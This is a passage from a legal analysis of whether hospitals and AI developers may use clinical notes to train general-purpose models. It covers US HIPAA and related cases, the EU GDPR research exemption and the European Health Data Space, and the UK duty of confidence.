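Much of the commercial market in clinical data probably depends on the clause that lets vendors de-identify patient notes. Vendors of transcription, billing and record systems already hold notes from many hospitals, so they need only the right to de-identify them. A hospital negotiating the price of transcription may pay little attention to that right.

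### Epic's Cosmos database

Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, has published some of the terms on which it pools its customers' data in its Cosmos database. The terms show how far a vendor's rights can extend, although the contract relies on a limited data set instead of a de-identification clause.

Epic's *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025) applies to care providers that get access to Cosmos through ECU Health, a hospital system in North Carolina. Each provider sends Epic a limited data set covering its patient encounters and grants Epic and other Cosmos users a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to use the data, including for improving Epic's software. If the provider leaves, its past data stays in Cosmos. The contract caps Epic's liability to the provider at $100,000.

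The contract also makes the provider responsible for deciding whether the disclosure is lawful. That is uncertain, because HIPAA allows a limited data set to be disclosed only for research, public health or health care operations. Improving a vendor's software qualifies only if the work also serves one of those purposes. The licence's emphasis on analytics and research that improve healthcare helps, but the provider still bears the risk of being wrong.

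In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), Waxler, Blazek and colleagues from Epic, Microsoft Research and Yale used Cosmos to train a family of clinical foundation models called Comet. The training data were de-identified records of 118 million adults, containing 115 billion events such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. The largest model had 1 billion parameters and learned to predict the next event in a patient's history. Across 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat models trained for each task separately, though it did worse at predicting complications in patients treated for high cholesterol.

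Comet used no clinical notes, though the researchers say they could be added. Epic's *About Cosmos* now describes a model called Curiosity, trained on over 100 billion medical events, that predicts disease risk and length of stay.

A developer of a general-purpose model could not buy this data. According to Epic's *Cosmos Governance*, nobody may sell Cosmos data, individual records never leave its secure portal, and users see only fully de-identified data. The licence also excludes research done mainly for commercial gain. These limits are Epic's own, and HIPAA would impose few of them on another vendor that held de-identified notes.

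### Selling patient records

A hospital may not sell PHI unless each patient signs an authorisation that discloses the payment. The ban covers any disclosure for which the hospital receives remuneration, directly or indirectly, from the recipient. HHS has said that remuneration includes benefits other than money, so free software in return for identifiable notes could count.

There are exceptions. A hospital that discloses PHI for research may charge a reasonable fee for preparing and sending it, but may not make a profit. It may also pay a business associate to work on its behalf.

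HIPAA lets a hospital send identifiable notes to a contractor for de-identification, even if the hospital will not use the result. But if the contractor is an AI developer that pays the hospital for the notes, the arrangement would probably be a sale of PHI, because the business associate exception covers only payments from the hospital to the contractor. The hospital can avoid this by de-identifying the notes itself, or paying an independent company to do it, and then selling the de-identified notes to the developer.

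### Addiction-treatment records

A separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, protects records from addiction-treatment programmes that receive federal assistance. It covers records from specialist clinics and from addiction units within general hospitals, but usually not an emergency doctor's note that a patient had been drinking.

Part 2 generally requires the patient's written consent even for treatment, payment and health care operations. Since a 2024 revision, patients can give one consent for all future uses for these purposes. A hospital could rely on that consent to build its own tool, but the consent would not cover a developer's general-purpose model. Part 2 also restricts the use of these records against patients in court more strictly than HIPAA does.

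Properly de-identified records fall outside Part 2. But a mistake could do unusual harm, because a name left in a note from an addiction clinic reveals that the person sought treatment there. A hospital supplying notes for a general-purpose model would be wise to leave out the clinic's notes and search the rest of the archive for passages copied from them.

### *Dinerstein v. Google*

Patients have challenged a transfer of records to an AI developer in court. In 2017, the University of Chicago and Google began a project to predict readmissions and other medical events. The university gave Google the records of every adult treated at its hospital between January 2010 and June 2016, according to the trial court's opinion in *Dinerstein v. Google and University of Chicago*. The university had removed direct identifiers but kept dates, and the agreement prohibited Google from identifying anyone.

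Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in June 2015, sued on behalf of a proposed class. He had signed a form acknowledging that the university might use his information for research and that he would not be paid. He alleged breach of contract, consumer fraud, unjust enrichment, interference with his contract and invasion of privacy. He also asked the court to recognise a new claim for breach of medical confidentiality under Illinois law.

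The trial court dismissed the case in 2020, mostly because he had not stated a valid claim. In July 2023, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It held that he lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC* (2023) summarises how the court dealt with his theories:

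| Alleged injury | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|
| The transfer invaded his privacy | The records were anonymised, and he did not allege that Google had identified him |
| Google could identify him by matching dates with location data from its apps | The risk was speculative, since Google had promised not to and had not tried |
| The university broke its promise of confidentiality | A broken contract alone is not a concrete injury |
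| He overpaid for care, or deserved a share of the proceeds | He showed no loss of his own, and the defendants' gain was not his loss |

The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether the transfer was lawful, and the constitutional rule on standing does not bind state courts. The decision is therefore a narrower win than Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) suggests in calling it "a major win for privacy compliance officers".

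A case about a general-purpose model could also turn out differently. If a model gave a stranger Mrs Alvarez's name and diagnosis, she could complain of an actual disclosure rather than a predicted one. The risk of re-identification is also less speculative now that AI agents can search the web for a person described in a text. But a patient would still have to show that this risk applied to her own record, and a developer that had bound itself not to identify anyone could still rely on *Dinerstein*.

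### Lawsuits over recorded consultations

Newer cases concern AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. In November 2026, a mother using the name Jane Doe filed a proposed class action in federal court against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. She alleges that the hospital used Abridge's scribe to record her children's visits without meaningful consent, and that nobody told the family the tool was recording (WHIO, *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool*, 2026).

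The complaint also concerns training. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports an allegation that the recordings went to Abridge's servers and that the company used them to improve its products. The children's care included mental health services. The mother wants damages and an order stopping the hospital from using the tool. The hospital told Van Alstin that it strongly disputes the allegations and that it uses secure, HIPAA-compliant technology.

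The case has just begun. Van Alstin writes that it has class-action status, but WHIO reports only that it was filed, and a judge normally decides much later whether a case can proceed for a whole class.

Ohio's wiretapping law may not help the family much. Under both Ohio and federal law, one participant's consent to a recording is generally enough, and the clinician presumably agreed. Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid the federal rule by showing that someone made the recording to commit a crime or another legal wrong. A claim about the transfer to Abridge could be stronger, because Ohio's Supreme Court held in *Biddle v. Warren General Hospital* (1999) that patients can sue over the unauthorised disclosure of their medical information.

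Other states, including Pennsylvania, require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a new class action in Pittsburgh that relies on Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. California has a similar rule, and *AI Scribes Are Now Recording Millions of Doctor Visits* (Medical Daily, 2026) describes a lawsuit there against Sharp HealthCare, which it dates to January 2026, alleging that patients were not properly asked for consent.

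A right to de-identify is a poor defence to these wiretapping claims, because removing names from a recording does not make it lawful if the clinician made it unlawfully. Audio is also harder to de-identify than text, because Safe Harbor treats voice prints as identifiers. A vendor could delete the audio and train only on edited transcripts, which would reduce the privacy risk but would not resolve the question of consent to the recording.

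Patients may struggle to find out what a vendor holds. In one of the first rulings on the subject, a Washington judge decided that patients had no right to exam-room recordings, according to the AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The judge treated the audio as administrative, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. The ruling concerned patients' access and does not permit vendors to train on the recordings.

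### Who can sue, and what binds the developer

HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. They can complain to HHS, which can investigate and impose penalties, and state attorneys general can bring cases on residents' behalf. Patients who want damages need to sue on another legal basis, such as Ohio's claim for breach of medical confidence. Some state courts let patients use HIPAA as evidence of how carefully a hospital should have acted.

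California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act goes further by letting a patient claim $1,000 for a negligent release of medical information without proving financial loss. If a leak affected all of the hospital group's million patients, the claims could in theory reach $1 billion. But California courts have required evidence that an unauthorised person actually viewed the information, so a file that nobody opened would not be enough. Logs showing that a chatbot had repeated patients' notes to its users could supply that evidence.

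Other laws still bind developers that HIPAA does not cover. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and has ordered companies to delete models. Texas's medical privacy law covers many companies that merely possess patient information, and it restricts re-identification.

Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers companies that HIPAA does not. They need consent to collect or share a consumer's health data beyond what is necessary for a service she requested, and a separate signed authorisation to sell it. Consumers can sue over violations. The Act exempts PHI and patient data de-identified to HIPAA's standard, so it would probably not cover notes that had passed an expert's review. A developer might lose the exemption if it received poorly de-identified notes or later identified the patients.

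California regulates de-identified patient data more directly. A contract to sell or license it must prohibit re-identification if either party does business in the state. The buyer or licensee may not pass the data on unless the recipient accepts restrictions at least as strict. This is awkward for a developer whose model repeats whole passages from the notes, because its customers will not have accepted these restrictions unless the developer adds them to its terms of use.

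### What the hospital group could agree to

The developer could offer the hospital group several kinds of deal, and HIPAA treats them very differently:

| The developer's proposal | Likely position under HIPAA |
|---|---|
| Build a readmission tool for the group using identifiable notes | Permitted as operations, under a business associate contract |
| Reuse those identifiable notes for its general-purpose model | Not permitted without authorisation or another legal ground |
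| Pay for identifiable notes and de-identify them itself | Probably a prohibited sale of PHI |
| Pay for notes that the group has already de-identified | Permitted |

The last proposal is the developer's best route to the full archive. The group would keep control of the editing and could charge whatever the developer would pay. The group should leave out psychotherapy notes and the addiction clinic's notes. Because HIPAA would no longer protect the edited notes, the contract should ban re-identification and resale, and name the models the developer may train.

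If the contract for the readmission tool includes a general right to de-identify the notes, the developer can make its own de-identified copy and train the general-purpose model on it anyway, without paying for the notes. The group should strike out that clause or allow de-identification only for work on the tool.

The group should also read its existing contracts before negotiating. If its transcription company already has an unrestricted right to de-identify the notes, the developer could buy a copy from that company without asking the group.

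## Does EU law's research exemption cover general-purpose models?

An EU hospital needs a legal ground even to prepare its notes for a developer, whereas a US hospital can de-identify its notes and sell them. Without patients' consent, the EU hospital's best hope is the GDPR's exception for scientific research. Private companies can use this exception, and the GDPR's concept of research is broad. But the exception applies only where an EU or national law allows the research, and those laws were mostly written with health research in mind. A study of what models learn from clinical notes could well qualify, but training a commercial general-purpose model for release probably would not.

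### Two permissions for one training run

Anyone who trains a model on patients' personal data needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception to Article 9's ban on processing health data. A hospital also needs both before it sends clinical notes to a developer. If the developer has no realistic way to identify the patients, then under *EDPS v SRB* the GDPR may not apply to the developer's use of the notes.

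Article 6 is the easier of the two. The EDPB's draft guidelines on research list four main bases: consent, a legal obligation, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interest. A public-interest task must be set out in EU or national law, though that law can cover a private company's work. Legitimate interest needs no such law. The controller weighs its interest against the patients', and can often give significant weight to genuine research, whether or not it is commercial. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, which will rule it out for many public hospitals. A private hospital group could try to rely on it, but would have to consider what its patients reasonably expect. Few patients would expect a company to train a chatbot on their records, even if many would expect a university hospital to study them.

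Article 9 has no equivalent of legitimate interest, the basis that AI companies usually rely on. The EDPB notes that medical research based on legitimate interest still needs a separate exception under Article 9. Hospitals' everyday exception covers providing care and managing health services, not building a product for the general public. Another exception covers information that people have clearly chosen to make public, which patients have not done with their hospital notes. The realistic choices are therefore explicit consent and research.

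### What the research exception demands

Article 9(2)(j) lifts the ban where the processing is necessary for scientific research and an EU or national law provides for it. That law must be proportionate to its aim and contain specific measures to protect patients. A company whose work is scientific must still name the law, and the EDPB expects it to show that the law applies to its particular use of the data. If the work creates risks that the lawmakers didn't anticipate, the company may need safeguards beyond those in the law. Memorisation is a plausible example, since many research laws are older than large language models.

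Article 89 also requires researchers to use data that no longer identifies anyone if they can reach their goal with it. The EDPB reads this as a preference for anonymous data, then pseudonymised data, with directly identifying data allowed only where strictly necessary and proportionate. The developer would therefore struggle to justify using real names, as it would before a US ethics board. A project that uses health data on a large scale also needs a formal assessment of its risks to patients.

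The exemption requires a supporting law, so the answer also varies by country. The EDPB lists research laws from Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Italy and Sweden as examples, but had not analysed any of them. Member states may also add their own conditions for health data, so a training project that is lawful in one could be unlawful in another.

### From care to research, and from research to a product

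Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one, and it must normally assess compatibility itself. Research is an exception, because Article 5 presumes that it is compatible with the original purpose. A hospital therefore doesn't need to apply the compatibility test before using its treatment notes for research, and the EDPB confirms that the same is true before it passes them to another organisation for that organisation's research. The hospital still needs an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception, although hospitals sometimes treat the presumption as permission to go ahead.

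The presumption also does not apply when an organisation collects data for research and later wants to use it for something else. The organisation then has to run the compatibility test. Suppose a developer trains a model as a research project and then sells access to it. If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR does not govern the sale. If they do contain personal data, the developer is now using patients' data commercially and needs both a compatible purpose and a new Article 9 exception.

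In an example from the EDPB, a research institute gathers social media posts to study a dialect, then reuses them to build a spelling app. The presumption of compatibility covers the app because the institute is building it to collect data for its next study, on how people's writing improves. The example does little to help a developer of a general-purpose model, whose API isn't built to collect data for a study.

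A developer would also have trouble keeping the notes for later models. The GDPR lets researchers store data for longer than usual, but the EDPB does not accept research in general as a reason for doing so. Researchers must name at least an area of research, and the future projects must be reasonably foreseeable, so a plan to use the notes for whatever model comes next would not qualify.

### The EDPB's six factors

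Under Recital 159 of the GDPR, scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include "technological development and demonstration" and privately funded work. A developer could reasonably start its case for the exemption here, because building a new kind of language model is technological development in the ordinary sense.

The EDPB says that the concept of scientific research "may not be stretched beyond its common meaning" and gives six factors for deciding whether a project qualifies. A project that meets all six is presumed to be research. One that misses some may still qualify, but the controller has to justify treating it as research, and each missing factor weakens the case.

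| Factor | How a commercial general-purpose model does |
|---|---|
| A methodical approach, usually with a hypothesis and a research plan | Partly. Developers plan and measure training closely, but "more data will help" is a thin hypothesis |
| The ethical standards of the field | Doubtful without an ethics review |
| Verifiable results that others can criticise, and that the researchers share | Weak. Trade secrets are a legitimate limit, but outsiders can check little if the data, methods and weights are all secret |
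| Qualified researchers who are free to choose their questions and publish | Mixed. The staff are qualified, but the company's product plans usually decide what they train and publish |
| An aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, alongside any commercial aim | Arguable |
| Potential to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways | Likely for a frontier model, unlikely for routine retraining |

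In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up and a university set up a joint group to study bias in generative AI models. They win a grant that requires established scientific methods, an ethics board reviews the project, and they publish a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB considers this research, even though the start-up may use the results commercially. In another example, which the EDPB does not consider research, a retailer's marketing staff analyse customers' purchases to plan their advertising and do not share the results with anyone.

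Training a general-purpose model falls somewhere between the retailer's analysis and the bias study. It is far more inventive than the retailer's analysis, but a typical training run for a product has the same main defects, because the company sets the aims and keeps the results. The bias study counts as research because of the study built around the model. A published comparison of models trained with and without the notes would be in a similar position, but its status as research would not extend to the product.

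A secretive developer could find it easier to call its work research in the United States than in the EU. Although Recital 159 is worded more generously than the US definition, the EDPB's factors include independence, ethics review and shared results, and the US definition requires none of these. The EDPB's guidelines are still a draft and do not bind the courts, so a court could give the recital more weight.

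The hospital's preparation of records for a developer can count as research only if the developer's project is research. The EDPB accepts that extracting, sorting and pseudonymising records can qualify when this work prepares for a project with a clear scientific objective.

### Germany and France

The EDPB's draft guidelines do not address national health-data law, as Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026) points out. For a hospital, national law may well determine the answer.

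Germany's Health Data Use Act, in force since March 2024, lets hospitals reuse records from their own patients' care without consent for quality assurance, statistics, and medical, rehabilitation or nursing research. Hospitals must pseudonymise the records, anonymise them as soon as the research allows, and tell the public about the projects. They may not pass personal data to third parties under the Act unless the patient agrees or another law permits it.

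A German hospital could therefore train a model on its own notes to study how early they reveal sepsis. It could hire an engineering company to do this, because the GDPR does not class a contractor that acts only on the hospital's instructions as a third party. But the hospital could not rely on the Act to give the notes to a developer training its own model. The developer might invoke section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which allows research on health data without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh the patients'. That test is hard to meet for a company with a product to sell, and some German states restrict the use of hospital records further.

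Germany has also opened its national research data centre to companies with a permitted purpose, such as training and testing AI systems for healthcare. The centre holds billing data on about 75 million people with statutory health insurance. This data may be valuable to developers of medical tools, but a developer looking for clinical language would find mostly codes. A developer of a general-purpose model would also have to explain how the model relates to healthcare.

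French law regulates a hospital's research database separately from each project that uses it. A hospital that wants to reuse its records for many studies sets up a health data warehouse. Under a standard that the CNIL, the French regulator, adopted in 2021, a hospital with a public-interest mission can declare that its warehouse complies and doesn't have to apply for authorisation. The hospital must pseudonymise the records, inform patients and set up a committee to assess projects, and only anonymous data may leave the warehouse. A warehouse that doesn't fit the standard needs the CNIL's authorisation.

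Each study then needs its own clearance. The researchers can commit to one of the CNIL's standard methodologies or apply for authorisation, and either way the study must serve the public interest. Cegedim Santé had no such authorisation when the CNIL fined it. A developer could make a good public-interest case for a model that spots drug interactions, but would find it much harder to make one for a model that also writes advertising copy.

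A German hospital can start its own research without asking a regulator, but it has little freedom to share the notes. A French hospital can open its data warehouse to outsiders, but the regulator controls this more closely. Neither system is well suited to sending an archive to a developer's computers.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation will add a common route for the whole EU. Its rules on secondary use start to apply on 26 March 2029 for most data, including electronic health records, and in March 2031 for some other types, such as genetic data. A developer will then be able to apply to a public authority, called a health data access body, instead of negotiating with a hospital. The process has five steps:

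1. The developer applies, explaining its purpose, the data it needs and its safeguards. If it wants pseudonymised data, it must explain why anonymous data will not do.
2. The access body checks that the regulation permits the purpose, that the data is necessary and proportionate, and that the developer is qualified and has a lawful basis under Article 6. It normally has three months to grant or refuse a data permit, and can take three more.
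3. The hospital supplies the data to the access body, normally within three months. It can recover the cost of preparing the data.
4. The developer works on the data in a secure environment that logs what users do. It may download only non-personal data.
5. The permit expires after ten years at most, with one possible extension, and the data is deleted within six months. The developer must publish its results within 18 months of finishing the work, and they may contain only anonymous data.

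Hospitals can currently refuse a developer they don't trust, but under the regulation they must supply the data once the access body has granted a permit, and they can't charge a market price. Hospitals and developers may still make private agreements outside the scheme, but a permit doesn't cover those agreements, so they must satisfy the GDPR and national law on their own.

#### Permitted and prohibited purposes

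The regulation's permitted purposes include scientific research related to health or care, which expressly covers product development and the training, testing and evaluation of algorithms. The research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, medicines or medical devices, and aim to benefit people such as patients and clinicians. The EDPB treats this provision as a valid Article 9 exception for a researcher who relies on legitimate interest under Article 6. From 2029, a company with a suitable project will therefore no longer have to look for a national research law.

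The regulation lists training an algorithm as one kind of health research, so a training project must also meet the conditions for health research. Some summaries omit this and say simply that the regulation allows AI training. The developer of a general-purpose model has a decent argument that its project meets the conditions. People ask general-purpose chatbots about their symptoms every day, and a model trained on real clinical notes might benefit these patients by giving them better answers.

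An access body could accept that argument and still refuse the permit. It would have to decide whether using a million patients' notes is necessary and proportionate for a product that people mostly use for non-medical tasks, and the developer could not show in advance how much the notes would help. It might suggest a smaller sample or a version of the model for medical use instead. It would probably approve testing an existing model on the notes more readily than training on them, because testing needs less data and leaves no patient information in the weights.

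The regulation also prohibits using the data to make decisions that harm people, to set insurance premiums, to offer someone worse terms for a job or a loan, to advertise, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. Some of a general-purpose model's customers will be insurers and advertisers. The prohibitions probably don't apply to their use of the model if it no longer contains any patient data, because they are then not using the data. If the model does contain patient data, the developer should never have been able to take it out of the secure environment.

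#### The opt-out

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision later. An opt-out applies only to permits granted afterwards, so a patient who hears about a training project on the news may be too late to avoid it. This matters more for a trained model than for an ordinary study, because the model may stay on sale for years.

Countries may allow some uses despite an opt-out, but only for public bodies and organisations with public-health tasks, and only for important public reasons. A commercial developer is unlikely to benefit.

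An opt-out would give the developer far more records than a consent form would. If patients opted out at the 5.62% rate of England's national register, about 944,000 of the hospital group's million patients would remain, compared with the 330,000 estimated earlier for a consent form. Nobody knows what the EU rate will be, and it could rise sharply if newspapers reported that a chatbot company was training on hospital notes.

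### Can a trained model leave the secure environment?

The access body must check everything a user wants to download and may release only non-personal data. Staff can check a table of results by looking for figures that describe very few people, but they can't tell whether a model contains personal data by reading its billions of weights.

Whether a model may leave the environment therefore depends on whether its weights count as personal data. The Hamburg regulator holds that they never do, so any model could leave. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, the developer would first have to show that the risk of extracting personal data from the model is insignificant. An access body that followed the Hamburg view would be taking a considerable risk. Under the regulation, users who extract personal data from the environment can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and the body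 would have to answer to patients if it had approved a model that leaked their data.

A model like Stibbe and colleagues', which was trained on coded records, might well pass, but one like Ronaghi and colleagues' family-practice model would not. Access bodies will hold pseudonymised notes, which should help, but names that pseudonymisation missed in free text would remain a problem. Before releasing any model, an access body could reasonably require tests like those described earlier for the hospital group, with some patients' notes held back for comparison.

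If a model failed, the developer could leave it in the environment and let approved users send it questions there. This might suit a hospital research team, but it would not work for a product with a billion users.

There is also a practical obstacle, because the notes can't leave the secure environment. A developer that wants to train its frontier model on them would have to bring in the model and enough computing power to train it, and it will be reluctant to copy its most valuable asset onto somebody else's machines. A small model is much easier to train this way. The developer could also use the environment to find out what its model gets wrong about hospital care and then look for other data to fix it, provided that what it took away contained no patient information.

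### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would also change how the GDPR treats research and AI training. It would add a definition of research to the GDPR itself. Under the Commission's text, as reproduced in Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), research would have to add to scientific knowledge or "apply existing knowledge in novel ways", aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It could also serve a commercial interest.

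This definition would be easier for developers to meet than the EDPB's six factors. It repeats several of them almost word for word but leaves out independence and the sharing of results, which a commercial model is most likely to fail. The definition alone still wouldn't let developers use clinical records under the research exception in Article 9, which would continue to require a separate EU or national law.

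The European Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree about how to define research. According to Wyber, Aura Salla follows the OECD's account of research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would confine research to autonomous work in the public interest and drop the sentence about commercial interests. Other members want the text to confirm that developing and training AI can be research if it meets the general conditions. Amendments from far-left and far-right parties would exclude AI development. Wyber, who writes on behalf of researchers, universities and libraries, argues that a clear definition would give them more certainty than leaving regulators and courts to decide case by case. He also sees a tension in excluding AI development from research while the Commission pays to attract AI researchers to Europe.

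In their joint opinion of February 2026, the data protection authorities (the EDPB and the EDPS) welcomed the research proposals but asked for a clearer definition of research, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Science Europe, in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026, asks for research to be defined by its methods rather than by the innovation it might lead to. That approach is sensible, and it would help a careful study of clinical notes more than it would help a product.

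#### AI training and sensitive data

ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes two further changes the Commission proposed for AI. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. A new Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets.

In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the latest draft explicitly rejected Article 88c. Denmark complained that after this and other cuts it was "difficult to see any real simplification" for AI (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026). But the negotiating position that member states agreed in the Council that October contains a new Article 88 bis, which allows AI development on the basis of legitimate interest.

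The Council is stricter on sensitive data. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), training data may contain health data only if the company did not collect it on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

This exception is meant for a developer that scrapes the web and happens to pick up some patients' forum posts. Neither it nor the similar exception in the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping covers a developer that asks a hospital for its notes. Headlines about the Council freeing personal data for AI training could easily mislead a hospital into thinking otherwise.

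Supporters of the AI provisions mainly want legal certainty. AI companies already rely on legitimate interest to train models, but as KIberblick notes, this has been legally contested, and the new article would settle the matter. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting both of the Commission's provisions. The exception for leftover sensitive data also addresses the problem that nobody can remove every mention of illness from a scrape of the web.

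The privacy group noyb calls the Council's article a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would automatically put AI companies' profits above people's rights, with no real new safeguards. KIberblick reads the article less drastically, because a company relying on legitimate interest would still have to weigh that interest against people's interests. Latvia objects, in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, that the GDPR is supposed to treat all technologies alike and that a special exception for AI could fragment the law. The data protection authorities have been more moderate about the exception for leftover data and, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, asked for clarity about its scope.

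None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Parliament expects to agree its position in February. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though the German objections Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment rather than health data. The Parliament may be late, because *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, describes a pause in its negotiations after a split inside the largest party group. EU leaders had asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). It now looks as if this package will miss that deadline.

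### The hospital group looks for a legal ground

If the hospital group is in the EU and the developer asks for all 10 million notes to train its general-purpose model, the group should refuse to rely on the research exemption. The project fails too many of the EDPB's factors, and neither German nor French law gives the group a legally safe way to hand over the archive.

Even if the group anonymises the notes for the developer, it still needs an Article 9 exception for the work of preparing them. Preparing data can itself count as research when the data is for research, but not when it is for a product. Anonymising records may well protect patients and be compatible with the purpose of care, but compatibility does not replace an exception. A cautious group would want explicit consent or a clear national rule before it started.

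A joint study would have a much better chance of qualifying for the exemption. The group and the developer could write a research plan on how clinical notes change a model's medical answers, submit it to an ethics committee and agree to publish the results whatever they are. The developer's engineers would train small models on pseudonymised notes inside the group's own environment, and the weights would stay there. In Germany, the group would have to run the study itself and engage the developer as a contractor. In France, it could run the study through its data warehouse, if it had one, and clear the project under the CNIL's rules.

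From March 2029, the developer could apply to a health data access body instead, and the group would have to supply whatever the permit covered. The group should use the time before then to find out what is in its archive. The access body will decide how to pseudonymise the notes and whether a model can safely leave the secure processing environment, but it will not know, as the group does, that the local abbreviation for the addiction clinic identifies a patient. The group could also start telling its patients now that they will have a right to opt out.

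## What does the duty of confidence add in the United Kingdom?

A hospital in England must satisfy the common-law duty of confidence as well as the UK GDPR to supply notes to a developer. Data protection law has exceptions for research and for running health services, but the duty of confidence has neither. Without the patient's consent, the hospital needs a legal requirement, an overriding public interest or an official approval that sets the duty aside. It can also remove whatever identifies the patient, which the court in the leading English case accepted more readily than data protection regulators do.

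### Meeting one law and breaking the other

The duty of confidence can make it unlawful to share patient records even when the sharing meets data protection law's specific conditions for using health data. Suppose an NHS hospital sends identifiable notes to a university for a sepsis study. The study is a task in the public interest, the UK GDPR's research exception covers the data, and the university keeps the files secure, so the hospital has met those conditions. If it neither asked the patients nor obtained an approval, it has still probably breached confidence, because the patients described their illnesses to get treatment. That breach may also violate the UK GDPR, which requires processing to be lawful in general.

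The public interest rarely justifies disclosure without the patient's consent. In *W v Egdell* (1989), the Court of Appeal allowed a psychiatrist to send the authorities a report on a patient who had killed five people and wanted to move towards release. A developer that wants to improve its chatbot's medical answers is not responding to a danger of that kind.

A hospital that satisfies the duty of confidence may still have to comply with the UK GDPR. Coded notes generally remain personal data for a hospital that can trace them to patients. Based on a case about pharmacists, however, a researcher who sees only the coded version might not breach anyone's confidence.

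### The pharmacist's conscience

In the 1990s, Source Informatics wanted to sell drug manufacturers information about what GPs prescribed. It offered pharmacists a small fee to supply the doctor's name and the drug details from each prescription, but not the patient's name. The Department of Health advised that this would breach patients' confidence. The company challenged the advice in *R v Department of Health, ex parte Source Informatics*. It lost in the High Court but won in the Court of Appeal in December 1999.

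Lord Justice Simon Brown asked whether the scheme would trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience. He held that it would not, because the duty protects patients' privacy and the scheme did not threaten it. Patients do not own the information on a prescription, so they could not object merely because someone else would profit from it.

The ruling helps developers considerably because a commercial purpose does not breach confidence if patients' privacy is safe. A hospital could in principle sell truly anonymous notes to a chatbot company. But Source Informatics wanted only a few fields from each prescription. A doctor who hands over a discharge letter has more reason to feel uneasy than a pharmacist who hands over the name of a drug, because even after software has searched the letter for names, other details may identify the patient, such as that she leads a choir and keeps bees.

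Since *Campbell v MGN* in 2004, English courts have developed a separate claim for misuse of private information, in which the first question is whether the person could reasonably expect privacy. A court considering clinical notes today would probably consider what patients expected as well as what troubled their doctors.

### Section 251 support

Some studies need identifiable records from too many patients to ask each one for consent. Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows ministers to make regulations that set aside the duty of confidence in such cases. The main ones are the Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002. Researchers apply to the Health Research Authority, which takes advice from its Confidentiality Advisory Group before deciding. A research ethics committee must also approve the study. The health secretary decides on applications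 for uses other than research.

The purpose must be medical, which includes medical research, diagnosis and the management of health services, and it must improve patient care or serve the public interest. Applicants must show they could not practicably achieve the purpose another way, given the cost and the available technology. Support sets aside only the duty of confidence. The UK GDPR still applies, and support under these research approvals does not oblige a hospital to disclose anything.

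Approval can bring continuing obligations. The Confidentiality Advisory Group asked Our Future Health, a large volunteer study, to report on how it was involving patients, according to minutes of 5 June 2025 from NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025). Section 251 covers England and Wales, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own arrangements.

### The national data opt-out

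Since 2018, patients in England have been able to register a national opt-out from the use of their confidential information for research and planning. It mostly matters when an organisation relies on section 251 support. The main exceptions are:

- the patient has agreed to the particular use
- the information no longer identifies the patient, under the ICO's standards for anonymisation
- a law or court order requires the disclosure
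- there is an overriding public interest
- public health bodies need the information to deal with an infectious disease or a similar risk

A separate "type 1" opt-out, which patients register with their GP practice, stops the practice from sharing identifiable records for most purposes beyond their care.

How a project is described can determine whether the national opt-out applies. At the same June 2025 meeting, NHS England's advisers considered a study of heart-valve patients from Leeds. The application described it as research, but an internal assessment described it as service evaluation. The advisers asked which it was, because research might need an ethics review and have to honour opt-outs.

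Campaigners object most to the exception for anonymous data. HSJ reported that the ICO had found NHS Digital's anonymisation of hospital data consistent with the ICO's code, but had added that the code was only a guide. In the same report, campaigners said that NHS Digital was ignoring patients' right to opt out. In April 2016, the ICO criticised NHS Digital for failing to honour an earlier type of opt-out, according to Digital Health News.

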